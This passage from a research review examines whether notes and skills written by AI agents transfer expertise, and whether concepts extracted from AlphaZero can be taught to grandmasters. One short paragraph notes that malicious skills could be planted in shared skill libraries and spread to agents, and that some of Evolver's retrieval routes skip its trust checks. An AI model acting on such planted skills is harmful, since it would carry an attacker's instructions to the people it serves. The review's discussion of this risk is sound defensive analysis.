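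*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked at the notes more directly. In its system, released in April 2026, one or more agents work on a problem for hours and share folders of past attempts, notes and skills. The agents decide what to read and write down, whereas AlphaEvolve selects from its program archive by preset rules. Periodic reminders prompt CORAL's agents to reflect and tidy up their notes.

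On standard tasks, the agents wrote only about 0.05 notes or skills per attempt, mostly logs of parameter changes. On two hard tasks they wrote 0.55 and 0.68 per attempt, and these were more substantive. In one, speeding up a program on a simulated processor, they recorded which part of the processor was the bottleneck. In the other, packing irregular shapes, they kept a folder of approaches that had never worked.

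Consulting notes was also associated with more improvement on the processor task. Attempts that used notes set a new best score 55% of the time on that task, compared with 26% on standard tasks. But these rates come from different tasks, and within the standard tasks, attempts that consulted notes improved only 2 percentage points more often than attempts that did not.

Even within one task, a large gap between the success rates of attempts with and without notes would be only a correlation, because the agents chose when to consult the notes. Suppose an agent makes 50 careful attempts, half of which succeed, and 50 quick ones, a tenth of which succeed. It reads the notes before 40 of the careful attempts and 10 of the quick ones, and the notes are useless. Attempts with notes then succeed 21 times out of 50 (20 + 1), or 42%, and attempts without them succeed 9 times out of 50 (5 + 4), or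 18%, so the notes seem to more than double the success rate. The bias can also go the other way, since notes accumulate late in a search, when improvements are hardest to find.

Qu and colleagues therefore also ran single agents that could not create notes or skills. Results got worse on all three tasks. The program in the processor task needed 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350, and scores fell from 80.2 to 77.3 on the packing task and from 4,566 to 4,444 on a scheduling task. These are averages of four runs each. Because the researchers made the change themselves, this is much better evidence that the notes helped. However, runs on the first two tasks had no fixed budget and continued until progress stopped, so agents with and without notes may have used different amounts of compute. The result also doesn't show that the content of the notes helped, because writing down what it has learned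 may help an agent plan its next attempt even if no agent reads the note.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by having one agent write guidance and another read it. They ran the scheduling task five times and copied each run at three points. In each copy, a reviewing agent read the transcripts so far and wrote guidance for the next agent, while the original run continued without it. With guidance, the next agent beat the previous best score within two tries in 73% of the 15 copies, compared with 33% of the originals. After two more rounds, the guided run was ahead in 10 cases, level in 2 and behind in 3.

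If guidance made no difference, at least 10 wins out of 13 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests because the 15 comparisons came from only five runs. The reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, was also a much stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, which read its guidance. Opus may have recognised what was wrong from its own knowledge of scheduling more than from the log.

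### The controls a transfer claim needs

Showing that a note *transfers* expertise from one agent to another, in this reference's sense, takes four controls:

- Equal compute without notes. Writing and reading notes uses tokens, and an agent that spent the same tokens on a second attempt might do just as well.
- Irrelevant notes of equal length. Any extra text can change how a model behaves, for example by making it more careful.
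- Unseen tasks. A note from the same task may contain the answer.
- A different model as the reader. If only the model that wrote a note can use it, the note may be prompting that model's own habits.

In Evolver's main experiment, an agent attempted each task, Evolver extracted notes called "genes" from the transcripts, and the agent tried again with genes in its prompt. Over 320 pairs of attempts, success rose from 83.13% to 87.50% and token use fell by 24.24%. Based on the published totals, 15 attempts went from failure to success and one went from success to failure.

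This is less impressive than it looks because Evolver gave priority to genes from the same task, so the agent had notes on a problem it had already tried and usually solved. Zhang and colleagues also chose the final tasks partly because they had seen improvements or token savings on them, which alone could explain why only one attempt got worse. They call the set diagnostic and acknowledge that the test doesn't assess unseen tasks.

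Their token count also leaves out the tokens used to extract the genes. Genes saved about 398,000 tokens per task on average, so if extraction took a million tokens, a gene would produce a net saving only on its third use. In an experiment where each set of genes mostly serves one repeat of one task, extraction could use more tokens than the genes save.

*EverMine* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most careful comparison in this group. Its agents searched for formulas that predict the next ten minutes of cryptocurrency returns. The best formulas go into a portfolio of at most 30, and the score is the average correlation between the portfolio's predictions and the actual returns. Every run had the same budget. Half of the agents could save and revise skills, tools and research rules as they went, while the others kept the set they started with.

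Across 18 runs, saving skills made no consistent difference. With Qwen3.8-27B, the final correlation on the data the agents worked with was 0.0616 for agents that saved skills and 0.0609 for those that didn't. On later data the agents had not seen, the correlations were 0.0879 and 0.0883, respectively. With a DeepSeek model, the agents that saved skills did slightly worse on both sets. The uncertainty interval for every difference included zero.

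To isolate the effect of the skills, the researchers then stopped six runs at one quarter and three quarters of the way through and continued each from the same history and portfolio, with either the accumulated skills or the original ones. From the one-quarter point, the portfolios improved by 0.0016 on average with the accumulated skills and 0.0020 with the original ones. From the three-quarter point, they improved by about 0.0005 with either set. Across the 48 continuations, there was again no clear difference between the two sets of skills.

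The result seems to conflict with CORAL's, but the two tests differ in at least two ways. All of EverMine's agents could still consult their full history, so the experiment measured whether distilled skills add anything to the raw record. EverMine's target also changes as the agent works, whereas the processor in CORAL's task stays the same. Once a useful formula is in the portfolio, similar formulas are worth less, so a lesson can go out of date because the agent followed it successfully. EverMine also had too few runs to rule out a gain of about 4% with Qwen.

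The table shows which controls each study's comparison included.

| Study | Equal compute without notes | Irrelevant notes | Unseen tasks | Different reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (genes) | Partly: extraction is not counted | Yes, genes for the wrong subject or method | No | Partly: two models read the same notes |
| LabBook | Partly: equal cost, but against other kinds of system | No | No | No |
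| CORAL | Not shown: two of the three tasks had no fixed budget | No | No | No |
| AgentDiscover | Partly: the reviewer's work is extra | No | No | Yes, but a weaker one |
| Evolver | No | No | No | No |
| EverMine | Yes | No | No | No |

None of them tests unseen tasks, the most important control for a claim of transfer. EverMine's later data were new, but the agents' task was the same. ReasoningBank and ExpeL are closer to the right design, since both apply their lessons to later tasks. Zhou and colleagues propose a proper test that would use later tasks chosen in advance, record which version of the notes each agent used, and keep feedback from the test tasks out of the notes.

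### When notes do harm

The genes study has the clearest evidence that the content of a note matters. A gene for the wrong subject lowered the average score from 51.0% without notes to 49.4%, and a gene recommending the wrong algorithm lowered it to 48.8%. The gap between right and wrong genes was about five points, larger than the gap between right genes and none.

A relevant note that doesn't quite fit seems to be more dangerous than an obviously irrelevant one. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same programming tasks with different skills and confirmed 125 cases in which it failed with one skill but passed with another or with none. The skill was unsuited to the kind of task in only 2 of these cases. In 86, the agent loaded a skill on the right topic and then got a required part of the task wrong or left it out. One task required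 net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent forgot to multiply by 100 when the skill was loaded.

Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent passed both with and without the skill but used more than twice as many tokens or took more than twice as long with it. The most common reason, in 67 cases, was too much checking. The skill listed tests that might be sensible for a large change, and the agent ran all of them for a small one. In another 43 cases, the reason was the length of the skill's text.

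These 307 cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers searched thousands of possible pairings for failures. SkillsBench, a benchmark they cite, provides better evidence of frequency. Skills helped on average there but lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks. Both studies mostly used skills that people had curated or published online, so notes that a model extracts from logs without human review could well be worse.

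Notes can also do harm by making agents too similar. Ahmed and colleagues argue that shared notes encourage agents to follow the current leader and agree too early, though they cite this as a known weakness and don't measure it. Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing three ways of running several agents on tasks to speed up code for graphics processors: working independently, sharing findings, and sharing findings while taking on different research roles. The last produced code that took up to 27.5% less time to run than code from independent agents, and up to 33.9% less than code from agents that only shared findings. Together, these figures imply that in at least one case, sharing alone produced code that took at least about 10% longer to run than code from independent agents. Zhou and colleagues' system limits the risk of agents becoming too similar by passing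 an unsolved problem to at most one other agent, though it can send solutions to every agent that might need them.

A lesson can also lead agents to reject options that nobody then checks. In EverMine, the agents wrote rules for rejecting weak formulas before testing them fully. Li and colleagues went back to two batches in which such rules had rejected 11 of 12 candidates, and tested all of them. Four of the rejected formulas would have improved the portfolio if the agent had added them individually. But when the researchers added every rejected formula in order, the final portfolios were slightly worse than the originals, partly because each addition changed the value of the next. The rules were therefore wrong about some formulas, but following them did no overall harm. The test covered only 12 candidates from a single run, so it is more useful as an example of how to audit a rule than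 as evidence of how good such rules usually are.

Someone could also plant a harmful note on purpose. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), a study of when agents can reuse skills from their own past work, warns that malicious skills could spread the same way useful ones do. The risk is greatest for libraries that accept notes from strangers, as EvoMap's network does. Evolver can mark imported notes as untrusted, but some of its retrieval routes don't apply the same checks.

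### What the reading model already knew

A note can help by giving its reader new information or by reminding it of something it already knew, and the tide notes do both. Any current language model has read that data files sometimes mix units, so the first lesson is mostly a reminder to check. The log may be the only record that a particular gauge reads 9.99 m when it fails. Reminders are useful, but somebody could have written them without the log, so they are poor evidence that a system has recovered expertise from it.

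Much of the measured gain could come from reminding models of methods they already know. In the genes study, keywords alone produced a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the full gene. A list such as "peak detection, unit conversion" contains no method, so the models must have supplied it. The stronger model gained nothing from genes, perhaps because it already avoided the mistakes that genes are meant to prevent.

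Other gains come from sources outside the log. Wang and colleagues report that an agent using genes scored 27.14% on CritPt, a demanding benchmark, while the underlying model scored 17.7% without them. In that run, the agent selected genes 210 times, taking 148 from research papers, 44 from its own earlier work and 18 from a built-in set. Most of the notes it used were therefore summaries of published science. The comparison was also between a whole agent system and a bare model.

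A simple control would separate these effects. Have the same writer produce a second note of equal length from the task description alone, without seeing any log, and give it to a second group of readers. The log's contribution is then

log's contribution = score with the log-based note − score with the note written without the log

For example, if readers score 50 with no note, 56 with a note written without the log and 58 with the log-based note, the log-based note adds 8 points, but only 2 of them come from the log. AgentDiscover could easily run this test by asking Opus to advise Haiku before Opus has seen any transcripts.

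## Teaching recovered knowledge to people

Knowledge that transfers between machines may not transfer to people. An AI agent can act on a note as soon as it is in the prompt, but a person has to remember the note, notice when it applies and work out the consequences in her head. The most complete test with people is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters. McGrath and colleagues had earlier probed AlphaZero for concepts that people already use, but Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack, without knowing in advance what those might be.

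### From a line of play to a concept vector

AlphaZero combines its network with a search. From a given position, the search tries many lines of play (sequences of moves and replies), and AlphaZero picks the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues assumed that a plan lies behind this choice, and that the plan shows up in the activations as a direction that is stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. They looked for such directions as follows:

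1. Go through AlphaZero's own games and pick positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. Elo is the standard rating scale in chess, and a gap of 75 points means that the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. Whatever separates the two versions is something AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.
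2. Run the search and save the activations at every step of the chosen line and of a worse one. Leave out pairs that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.
3. Find the vector v with the smallest total size that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

   minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

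Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, and T is the length of the lines. If the plan works by preventing something, reverse the inequality.
4. Add rejected lines that diverge from the chosen line later, and require v to satisfy all the comparisons.

Minimising Σ|vᵢ| pushes most entries of v to zero, as the similar penalties in probes and sparse autoencoders do. Suppose that a layer has only three activations, with these values:

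| | After one move | After two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen line | (4, 1, 3) | (5, 3, 1) |
| Rejected line | (2, 2, 2) | (3, 2, 2) |

The first activation is 2 higher along the chosen line at both steps. The other two favour the chosen line at one step and the rejected line at the other. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) therefore scores the chosen line 1 point higher both times. So does (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), but its total size is 1.1 instead of 0.5, so the optimisation picks the vector that uses only the first activation. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the published inequality, so a working program has to demand some minimum margin. The example uses 1.)

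Real layers are much larger. The researchers worked mainly with layer 19, which has 16,384 activations, and with the layer that produces the moves. One search gives far fewer than 16,384 inequalities, so many different vectors satisfy them, and some of these vectors describe only a single position.

Schut and colleagues chose these two layers by counting how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. They took the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. They also checked whether AlphaZero's positions were more varied to begin with, but the counts for the raw input were almost the same (728 and 730). Even so, an extra direction could reflect an unusual arrangement of pieces as easily as a new idea.

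The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, also describes *concept amplification*, which tests whether steering the network with a concept vector changes its choice of moves as expected. A vector that passes this test has some effect on play, but it may still represent something every chess player knows.

### Filtering by teachability and novelty

Before showing anything to a grandmaster, the researchers tried to teach each concept to a student network. They first collected *prototypes*, positions where the concept's vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. The student was the latest training checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. It could therefore play chess but apparently hadn't learned the concept. They trained it to match the finished version's move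 probabilities on some of the prototypes, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the others. Filtering the candidate concepts by this measure removed 97.6% of them.

Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. In the plotted examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that AlphaZero had needed another 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. This is good evidence of transfer to a machine, because the experiment tested students on unseen positions and included a matched control. It is weaker evidence that each vector isolates one idea. Students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so the prototypes may simply be good training material for chess in general.

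The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, and then from the main directions for AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this value was positive for every number of directions they used. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. If the search had started with 10,000 candidates, 240 would have survived the first filter and 175 both.

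A concept could pass this filter by a tiny margin, with errors of 0.40 and 0.39, for example. The filter also compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that she rarely gets the chance to play. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since any new idea will resemble familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage. But they claim that a combination of familiar ideas can still be new.

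### The test with four grandmasters

Lichess's *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held a world title of some kind. Schut and colleagues don't say which participant got which results.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that no other grandmaster was given, and each test had four puzzles per concept. In the first phase, they solved puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines it had considered. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received a name or description of any concept, and the puzzles weren't labeled by concept.

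The preprint reported the results as percentages, and the journal version gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

The preprint reports a score of 44% for the fourth grandmaster afterwards, which is 7 of 16 and would make the total 24 of 52. The journal's table lists 7 of 15 but still shows an improvement of 6 percentage points, which is correct only for 7 of 16. One of the two figures is probably an error, but it barely changes the total.

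The puzzles used before and after teaching were different, so the second set could have been easier. The researchers reduced this risk by assigning puzzles to the two phases at random. A rough calculation suggests that if teaching had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 2 or 3% of the time. Luck is therefore a possible but not very likely explanation.

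The published statistics make the result look more certain than it is. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. They also report that scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. No set of whole-number score changes that matches those counts and totals 11 puzzles (13 × 0.85) has a standard error below about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 implied by the published figures.

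Even if the improvement is real, it isn't clear what caused it. The experiment on grandmasters had no control group, although the one on student networks did. By the third phase, the grandmasters had learned that the natural move was usually wrong and that AlphaZero tended to play quiet, surprising ones. This alone could have helped them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious moves routinely.

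The scoring makes this explanation more plausible. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, even if another move was just as good. The puzzles came from positions where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose a different move, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been nearly as good. A grandmaster who got better at predicting which of several similarly good moves AlphaZero would choose would score higher without playing better. The researchers could reduce this problem by having a strong engine evaluate every answer and reporting how much worse each one was than the best move.

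### One concept in detail

Schut and colleagues describe one concept for which a grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, then retreated to e3 after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The seemingly wasted move leaves Black's king slightly weaker because the pawn is now on h6. In one of AlphaZero's lines, this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

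In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a modest queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" and the pawn advance "not natural".

It is hard to say what these two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that both exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals and often improve the placement of White's pieces. Their graph of how the new vector relates to known concepts links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They concede that their descriptions may not capture the concept fully, and a chess coach couldn't teach it from them. If the grandmaster did learn it, the knowledge was tacit in both the network and the player.

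The score is also weak evidence. A player whose success rate stayed at 25%, the group's average before teaching, would still get at least two of four puzzles right 26% of the time.

For the other 5 of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters did no better or did worse after teaching. The researchers mention differences in puzzle difficulty and overthinking as possible reasons, but they withhold the individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can't check these explanations. Lichess offers another reason, which is that grandmasters often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. The bishop puzzle fits this account well, because provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea, but it is hard to see that this makes a queen sacrifice work at the end of an 11-move sequence.

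The test would better separate a missing idea from a failure of calculation if, before analysing a position, the player listed every move she thought worth considering. If AlphaZero's move isn't on the list, she probably lacks the idea. If she lists it and then rejects it, she has the idea but has misjudged its consequences. Examples might teach her a missing idea, but correcting a misjudgment would need better calculation or a rule about when the idea works.

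### What Go players learned without looking inside

Go players have had superhuman programs to study since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its move 37 in the second game, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and his colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's own choice. According to Scientific American, the average quality of human moves stayed about level for 66 years, then started to rise after AlphaGo's victories.

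Players also began to make previously unseen moves more often and earlier in the game. New moves had tended to be worse than established ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they were associated with better play. This suggests that professionals did more than copy the program's openings, although a move that a player had copied from a program at home would also count as new if no person had played it on record.

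The timing suggests how they learned. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of 1.3 million moves, found that professionals improved once they could observe the program's reasoning, and not when they could see only its moves. The essayist Henrik Karlsson notes that the change came 18 months after AlphaGo's match, around when Leela Zero, a free Go program, appeared. With such a program at home, players could try their own moves, see how the estimated chance of winning changed and follow the program's replies, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo's published games.

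"Reasoning" here means evaluations and lines of play, which any user can see on screen. The study is evidence that people learn more from a program they can query than from a list of its moves, but it isn't evidence that looking at activations helps.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making*, found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves. Players' choices became more like the program's, and the gains were largest early in the game, when uncertainty is highest. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, put the effect at about two percentage points within two years, and younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

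A rise over time could have other causes, such as better training in general. The nearest thing to a control group is Go players doing military service in South Korea. Bilalić and colleagues report that these players had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The comparison is imperfect because military service probably also leaves less time for Go.

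### What chess players took from AlphaZero

Chess programs were already stronger than the best people by the early 2000s, so AlphaZero was not players' first superhuman opponent, but it gave them a new style to study. Its makers released only ten of its games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. A book with many further games and analyses followed in January 2019. That June, Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, said that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had become "a very different player in terms of style".

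Bilalić and colleagues looked for such effects in more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players, including the top 20 in the world from 1985 to 2021. The quality of play improved fairly steadily over the whole period. They found no significant effect of neural-network programs on the best players so far. (Their introduction also says that the best players improved markedly in the late 2010s, which is hard to square with this result.)

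Their finding doesn't contradict Carlsen. A player can adopt new plans that are about as good as his old ones. If his opponents study the same games, any advantage may soon disappear. Top players also have little room left to improve, so even a useful idea may not show up in an average over all their moves.

Access to ordinary chess computers seems to have helped less exceptional players. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that West German players improved more than Soviet players in the 1980s, when West Germans could buy chess computers and Soviet players mostly couldn't. The computers didn't explain their moves and were too weak to teach the world's best players, but they were always available to play against.

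### What extraction adds to studying games

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study saw positions, moves and lines of play rather than concept vectors, the same kind of material Go players get from a program at home. The extraction affected only which positions the grandmasters saw, so any benefit from looking inside AlphaZero must come from choosing and grouping positions better than a coach or a simple program would.

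Grouping positions by what the network computes could help players considerably, because it might reveal patterns that nobody would find by comparing boards. A player can't read thousands of AlphaZero's games closely, and two positions that call for the same plan may look nothing alike. But Schut and colleagues also chose positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and that step needs no access to activations. The grandmasters might have learned just as much from difficult positions with AlphaZero's solutions, chosen without the concept vectors.

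A fair test would teach some players with puzzles grouped by concept vector and others with puzzles that had passed only the disagreement step. The two sets should be equally hard and the players should spend the same time on them. Both groups would then solve the same new puzzles, including some from concepts that neither had studied. The contribution of looking inside the network is

gain with grouped puzzles − gain with ungrouped puzzles

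If grouped puzzles raised the score from 25% to 47%, as in the study, and ungrouped ones raised it to 37%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 380 answers from each group of players. At 12 puzzles per player, that is more than 30 players per group, and there aren't enough world champions to fill both groups. Ordinary grandmasters or strong amateurs could take part instead, but Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn what lies beyond it.

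Even four grandmasters could have provided some evidence. Each could have studied two concepts with grouped puzzles, spent equal time on ungrouped puzzles, and then taken a test on those two concepts and two they had not studied. Scores that rose only on the studied concepts would have made the case for the vectors much stronger. An equal rise on all four would probably have come from practice or a better sense of which moves AlphaZero tends to choose.

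### Rules a machine wrote for people

Other researchers have tested machine teaching on easier material and with better comparisons. The British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a suitable standard in 1988. A system meets his *ultra-strong* criterion if it teaches people what it has learned and they then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

Stephen Muggleton and his colleagues applied this standard in 2018 to Metagol, a program that learns short logical rules about relations from examples. One such rule might be that X is Y's great-grandparent if X is a parent of a parent of a parent of Y. Participants couldn't work out the relation from examples on their own, but they could apply Metagol's rule correctly once they had it.

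Metagol produces a statement in words and symbols, whereas Schut and colleagues' method produces a vector and a set of puzzles. Participants in the Metagol experiment could therefore learn from the explanation itself instead of having to find the pattern again. Their task was also much simpler than chess, and somebody who already knew the relation could have written the same rule. The experiment is evidence that a machine can teach people something they would struggle to find themselves, but not that the knowledge was new to everyone.

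Explanations can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and others taught people to play simple two-player games using rules that a program had learned. Some explanations led to significantly better play than learning alone, and others to significantly worse. The researchers explain the difference with a *cognitive window*, which requires that a rule be simple enough for a person to take in and that following it take less mental work than solving the problem without it.

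Noughts and crosses can illustrate the second condition. The rule "make a move that threatens two lines at once" is quick to apply, because the player only has to look at the lines through each empty square. A rule for an earlier move might be "choose a square from which, however your opponent replies, you can threaten two lines at once", which is just as accurate and not much longer. But with six empty squares, the player has to imagine 6 × 5 = 30 combinations of move and reply and apply the first rule to each. She may do better by ignoring the second rule and playing by feel.

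A rule's length is therefore a poor guide to whether people can use it. Before claiming that a rule is understandable, someone who extracts it for human use should count the steps needed to apply it to a typical case and have a few people try it. The comparison group should learn without an explanation, because comparing against people who received a different bad explanation could hide the harm done by the first.

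### What people can and cannot absorb

Some of the knowledge in a strong program consists of judgements a person can make without long calculation, such as that an unfashionable opening move is good or that a sacrifice is worth considering. The results from Go suggest that people learn this kind of knowledge quite well. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, when there are far too many possible continuations to work through. Early positions also recur from game to game, so memorised moves probably account for part of the gain.

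Other knowledge is useful only with a great deal of calculation. AlphaZero's bishop move works because of a detail that matters nine or ten moves later, counting both sides, and a similar position without that detail would need a different move. A player can learn to ask "Could I provoke a weakness before I retreat?" Asking takes little effort and will sometimes lead to a better move, but the player still has to calculate the answer. A player who learns to always provoke the weakness will sometimes lose because of it.

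Go is the clearest example of how much remains out of reach. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, was measured at 5,185. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Professionals have studied such programs every day for years and improved, but haven't come close to catching up. The ratings don't show how much of the gap comes from calculation and how much from judgement that nobody has yet managed to teach.

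Researchers could look for teachable concepts by testing AlphaZero without search, since its network can choose a move on its own. If the network still finds the right move in a puzzle, the judgement is in its activations, and a person might learn to recognise the same pattern. If AlphaZero finds the move only after searching thousands of positions, there may be no shortcut to learn. Researchers could sort puzzles this way before teaching and check whether people improve more on those the network solves alone. Passing this test would make a concept a better candidate for teaching, but a judgement that depends on thousands of activations at once may still be too complicated for a person to learn.

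People may also fail to pass on what they have learned. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a controlled experiment in which players solved a planning problem one after another, each able to learn from the player before. When one player was an algorithm, the people immediately after it did better, but the gain soon disappeared along the chain, apparently because people went back to solutions that felt more natural.

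Go players may have kept their gains because they can keep consulting the programs and because opponents punish them for returning to old habits. A doctor or engineer who learned a counterintuitive rule from a network might have neither advantage. Anyone who teaches such a rule should test people again some months later and see whether they can teach it to a colleague. The AlphaZero study tested its grandmasters only once after the lessons, so we don't know whether they still use what they learned.
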